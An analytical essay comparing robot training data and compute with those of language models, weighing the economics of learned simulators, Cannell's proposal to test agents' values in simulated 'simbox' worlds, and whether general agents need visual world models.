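| Model or developer | Plain video (hours) | Video with recorded actions (hours) | What the actions are |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Cosmos models | 20 million | | |
| First Genie | 30,000 | | |
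| Pearce and colleagues | | about 75,000 | game controller inputs |
| Dreamer 4 | | 2,541 | key presses and mouse movements |
| Dong and colleagues | | 30,000 | tracked movements of people's hands |
| RoboJEPA | | 6,692 | robot commands |
| LingBot-VLA | | 20,000 | robot commands |
| Generalist | | 500,000 | movements of hand-held grippers |

The Cosmos figure comes from SourceForge, a software directory, and includes some simulated video. The last two rows come from charlottexia's *Would “The Great Parallel” for Embodied AI Come True?*, which also reports that the robotics company Rhoda has hundreds of millions of hours of web video. If that figure is right, Rhoda has at least ten times as much video as Nvidia used for Cosmos.

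RoboJEPA's total hours show how little robot data there is. Zholus and colleagues pooled 23 public datasets, but DROID's recordings of real Franka arms contributed only 138 hours of action. Another 482 hours came from a kitchen simulator. Cosmos had about 3,000 times as many hours of video as RoboJEPA had of robot activity.

Video without action labels can replace some of the missing recordings. Dreamer 4 learned to predict the effects of actions with labels for only a small share of its footage. But that result came from one game with one set of controls, whereas each type of robot has its own commands.

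Language models have had far more training data than robot models. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, estimates that a person would need 100 million hours to read a language model's training text, over 1,000 times the length of the largest robot dataset he considers. With Generalist's dataset of half a million hours, the ratio would be 200. These ratios are only a loose guide to how far robotics has to go, because an hour of reading isn't equivalent to an hour of gripping.

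Someone awake for 16 hours a day has about 117,000 hours of experience by the age of 20, less than a quarter of Generalist's total. But having more hours than a person isn't enough for a robot. People also choose what to try next and see what happens, which a fixed set of recordings doesn't allow, and current training methods probably extract less from each hour than people do.

### Training compute beside language models

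Epoch AI lists the training run for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs. Epoch also estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020. Companies rarely publish the compute used for their newest models, but if that growth has continued, the largest runs now use about ten times as much as Grok 4's.

| Model | Kind | Date | Training compute (FLOPs) | Grok 4 used |
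|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | robot policy | April 2025 | 6.1 × 10^22 | 8,200 times as much |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | robot world model | October 2026 | 9.5 × 10^22 | 5,300 times as much |
| GR00T-N1.5 | robot policy | June 2025 | 5.8 × 10^23 | 860 times as much |
| Largest first-generation Cosmos | video world model | 2025 | 3 × 10^24 | 170 times as much |
| GPT-3 | language model | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1,600 times as much |
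| GPT-4 | language model | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 24 times as much |
| Grok 4 | language model | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | |

By this measure, the biggest RoboJEPA model is smaller than GPT-3. The comparison slightly overstates the policies' compute relative to RoboJEPA's, because Epoch counts the training of any language or image model a policy started from, while RoboJEPA's figure appears to leave out its frozen encoder. The newest robot models in Epoch's data date from June 2025, before Cosmos 3 and Genie 4.

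Epoch AI finds that the largest models for robotic manipulation typically use about 1% as much compute as the leading models in other fields. It estimates that compute for the robotic models is growing about 4.5-fold a year, which is not fast enough to close the gap. Many of the best robotic models come from companies that also train huge language models, so access to compute is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Epoch attributes the gap to a shortage of data and perhaps to limits in robot hardware. If those limits eased, companies could scale up quickly with the computers they already have.

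Epoch bases its case for a data shortage on correspondence with robotics experts and on public comments. Sugi's *The limiting factor in physical AI isn't compute or architecture* quotes the same view from Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at Google DeepMind. RoboJEPA's error curve is already close to its estimated floor, which is measured evidence for this view, though from only one training recipe. If the experts are right, a hundredfold increase in compute alone would not give robots the gains it gave language models.

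### Can a simulator replace real experience?

Sherry Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, argues that AI agents should practise mostly in a world model. Agents became superhuman at Go and competition mathematics, where an attempt takes little time or equipment and a program can check the result. They have done worse where an attempt ties up a robot or takes days. Yang concludes that the main obstacle is now the time and equipment that interaction requires, rather than the learning algorithm. Under Yang's proposal, agents would act in the real world only occasionally, to test what they have learned and to collect data that improves both them and the world model.

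Slow feedback also causes a mathematical problem. By the time a real experiment finishes, the policy that chose the action may have changed many times. Training programs correct for this by weighting the result by

π_new(action) / π_old(action),

the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If each update makes an action 5% more likely, the weight after 100 updates is 1.05^100, or about 130. A few old results then dominate the training, and a program that caps the weights throws away much of what it learned. A simulator that answers in seconds avoids the delay.

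A simulator can only recombine what its data covers, as critics of this approach point out. If no recording shows how hard a certain jar lid is to turn, a million simulated attempts won't reveal it. But recombination can still be very productive. The rules of Go fit on a page, and programs have used them to find strategies that had not appeared in any human game.

In the robotics project DreamGen, according to Li, people used remote control to demonstrate one behaviour to a humanoid robot, picking up an object and putting it down. A video model then generated recordings of the robot doing other things in other places, which multiplied the data more than 300-fold. After training on these recordings, the robot could perform 22 behaviours that nobody had shown it. The video model most likely learned about those behaviours from the ordinary video it had trained on, so it reduced the need for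 robot data by drawing on a much larger supply of other data.

Whether that saves money depends on how much an agent learns from a simulated hour. Suppose a robot's remote operator costs $30 an hour, ignoring the cost of the robot. A simulated hour on an H100 costs $3.92, so the agent has to learn at least 13% as much from it as from a real hour for the simulation to be worth running. Even if the agent learns as much from each, the simulator has to replace about 310,000 real hours to repay an $8 million training run. Among the projects in the table, only Generalist has that many hours with recorded actions. A simulator is more likely to save money when many developers share it, and Introl's *World Models Race 2026* reports 2 million downloads of Cosmos. Savings are less likely for tasks involving contact, where learned simulators make many of their errors and developers need the most real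 data to correct them.

### The dispute over Cannell's simulated worlds

Much of this argument predates today's simulators. Jacob Cannell's *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022) proposes that, before releasing AI agents, developers raise them in simulated worlds, which it calls simboxes, to test whether they treat others well. The agents would live in low-technology or fantasy settings and wouldn't know they were in a simulation.

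Cannell argues that testing agents inside a simulation would add little to the compute needed to develop them. A brain uses the equivalent of perhaps 10^16 operations a second, so an agent of that size would need about 10^25 operations for 30 years of experience. Cannell expects simulating the environment to take far less. The simulator would calculate in detail only what some agent is observing and roughly approximate the rest, so the compute it needs would depend on the number of observers and hardly at all on the size of the world. Developers would run all their experiments inside the simulation, then train the final design once more outside it, so ideally the safety programme would require only one extra training run.

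Commenters on the post objected that training agents from scratch in a simulation would waste computation, because human text already contains the results of thousands of years of learning. They said the successful examples, such as agents that play Minecraft, came from toy worlds. A richer world would take more computation, they argued, and rendering only the parts someone is looking at would make it hard to keep the world consistent. One critic added that agents cut off from the internet would need a replacement for human culture, and that generating it in the simulation would take a great deal of computation.

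Cannell replied that Minecraft may already be complex enough, that more realistic physics would still need little compute compared with the agent, and that drawing on demand doesn't inherently make a world less consistent. Agents could learn language as children do, from people who talk to them. Cannell suggested that a thousand volunteers might each contribute a couple of weeks.

Current prices support Cannell's argument about cost if the agent is as large as Cannell assumes. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed does 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so the agent would need 25 of them. One more H100 could run a world like Dreamer 4's in nearly real time. Thirty years of experience would cost about $27 million for the agent and another $1.1 million, or 4% more, for the world.

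The Stanford slides show the same effect in a working system. The system could draw the scanned homes at 40,000 frames per second. With a small policy network, the full training loop ran at 13,300 frames per second, so drawing took roughly a third of the time. With a larger network, the loop slowed to 2,000, and drawing's share of the time fell to about 5%. But many agents that train in learned simulators are small. Comma's driving policy, for example, is smaller than its world model, so simulating the world takes more compute than running the policy.

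Consistency is harder to settle because the two sides had different kinds of simulator in mind. An ordinary game engine draws only what the player sees, but the world stays consistent because the engine keeps every object in a table, so a chest is still there when the player comes back. A video model has no such table and has to infer the chest from earlier frames. World Labs estimates that a naive design would have to generate over 100,000 tokens a second for 4K video at 60 fps, and consult well over 100 million tokens to keep an hour of it consistent. It calls this neither feasible nor affordable on today's computers. The memory a video model needs therefore grows with the history of the world, even if only one agent is watching.

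Systems from 2026 have avoided part of that requirement. *AlayaWorld* (2026) trains its model on damaged histories and on errors from its own rollouts. *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions* (2026) presents a single session of more than an hour in which scenes stay sharp and coherent. The evidence is sampled frames from 20 scenarios, which can show that the picture doesn't decay, but not that a house looks the same when someone returns after half an hour. *Matrix-Game 3.0* (2026) presents a model with a memory that runs at 720p and 40 fps, and notes that few open systems combine long memory, high resolution and real-time speed.

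Simboxes would be a particularly hard case because a society of agents has to share one history. If one agent burns down a barn, the others must find it burnt. For now, an engine that stores the state explicitly, perhaps with a neural network to improve the pictures, is more practical for Cannell's purpose.

The critics were closer to right about the need for human data. Language models can now write a simulated town's books and speak for its inhabitants, so filling a rich world takes much less work. But the culture in that world still comes from the human text the models were trained on. Even SIMA 2, the DeepMind agent that practises in Genie's worlds, started from a Gemini model, so it also depends on human data.

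Cannell also argues that the exact physics of a simbox hardly matters, because intelligence is general and can adapt to any world. Inexact physics may be enough for testing an agent's character, but a robot that has to carry real soup needs a simulator that models liquids accurately.

### Does a general agent need a visual simulator?

Yann LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, one of three prominent groups investing in world models for different reasons. Introl says AMI Labs raised €500 million to build systems that understand physics instead of only predicting text. LeCun wants these systems to predict without reconstructing pixels, which he considers a waste of capacity. If he is right, a general agent needs a world model, but that model doesn't have to generate graphics.

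World Labs argues that geometry, physics and dynamics are the world itself, while language is only an abstraction of it and pixels a projection. The knowledge needed to draw a cup, predict what happens when someone pushes it and pick it up is largely the same, so a model that simulates the world well should be able to support all three tasks. It would also need fewer robot recordings, which are scarce, because it could learn much of what they teach from abundant video. World Labs concedes that optimising for beauty can sacrifice the precision a robot needs, and the planning trials showed this mismatch between image quality and useful predictions.

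Google DeepMind hopes that agents using Genie will never run out of new situations, because they could practise in any world a user can describe. The Stanford slides offer some support for this. They conclude from work on generated houses that agents learn more from many diverse scenes than from a few photorealistic ones. That finding favours a generator that makes many different worlds, but it also suggests that developers could spend less on making them look real.

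The most general agents so far are built on language models. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes one engineer supervising Claude, Anthropic's model, as it translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days. Such a project takes thousands of decisions, and no part of it requires predicting an image.

ARC-AGI-3 is a more direct challenge, because it tests skills that supporters of world models care about. An agent enters unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions and must work out the rules by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra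 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 with the standard set-up.

These agents presumably have some knowledge of how their environments behave, as the theorem of Richens and colleagues suggests. But that knowledge can be stored in a language model or in notes and programs the agent writes, without any generated video.

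Still, success at digital tasks doesn't show that the same approach will work for a robot. A programming agent can run its code and read the error message within seconds, so its real environment is already as fast and exact as a simulator. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-3 also respond immediately and without noise. Yang's argument predicts success in these settings. A robot learning to fold shirts gets slow, noisy feedback, and the pressure of a grip is hard to describe in words.

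A visual simulator looks unnecessary for work on a computer. For physical work, the alternative is to collect more real data, and a simulator will be the better choice only if an agent learns enough from each simulated hour to justify its price. The policy π0.5 places objects more reliably than RoboJEPA does by planning, and Generalist is relying on half a million hours of recorded gripping.
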